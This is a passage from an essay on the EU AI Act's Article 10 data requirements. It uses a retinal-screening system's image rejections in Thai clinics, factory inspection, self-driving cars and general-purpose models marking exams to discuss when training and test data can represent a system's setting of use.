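A system built for a narrow purpose can still be unsuited to the places where people use it. Google developed a system to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted (21%) without grading them.

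Poor lighting was a major cause. Many nurses had to take the photographs in rooms they could not fully darken. The system had a strict quality standard and refused images with a little blur or a dark area, even if it could have made a confident prediction. Patients whose photographs it refused might have to travel to see a specialist.

The case shows a mismatch between the images that the system accepted and those that the clinics could produce. It is not evidence that the training set lacked dim photographs, because Beede and colleagues do not attribute the refusals to such a gap. Article 10(4) addresses this kind of mismatch by requiring data that reflect the setting of use. A developer who had first collected a few hundred photographs from these clinics would probably have seen the problem. Refusing doubtful images may have prevented some wrong diagnoses, but it left nurses and patients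 to deal with the mismatch.

### Narrow uses and general-purpose models

Such rules are most likely to be enough for a system that does one job in controlled conditions. For example, the developer of a factory camera that inspects a single product under fixed lamps can describe nearly all the conditions that matter, collect images in each of them and take a random sample from the production line. The factory can also keep those conditions from changing. A new type of image could still appear, such as one showing a product with an unfamiliar defect, but the developer has a realistic chance of finding the important gaps in the data and can limit the harm from the rest.

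A car on public roads is a harder case because its developer can restrict the weather and the type of road it drives in, but not what other people do there. Rules based on an ODD still help, since they require the developer to write down assumptions that an inspector can challenge. Whether the rules are enough depends on how well the developer searches for unknown scenarios and how quickly it responds when one appears.

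General-purpose vision-language models fit this approach badly. People upload sketches, X-rays, old letters and screenshots to the same model, so "sufficiently representative for the intended purpose" has no clear meaning. The AI Act regulates these models according to their capabilities, and Article 10 applies only to high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

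One reply is that the duties apply again when someone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a system that marks exams becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with a stated purpose and its own test data. The company may be unable to inspect the original training set, but it can still measure how well the system works. If it tests the system on 1,000 randomly chosen exam pages with known correct marks, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

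This reply works less well when nobody declares a high-risk purpose. Suppose a teacher photographs handwritten exams and asks an ordinary chatbot to mark them. The images and the possible harm are much the same as with the exam marker, but the chatbot's developer may never have tested it on children's handwriting. The developer could forbid such use in its terms, but many teachers would not read them. Extending Article 10 to every general-purpose model would not solve this by itself, because the developer would still have to decide which of the many possible uses its data should represent. A more workable rule might require developers to test their models on a published list of common uses, which would be extended as people report new failures.
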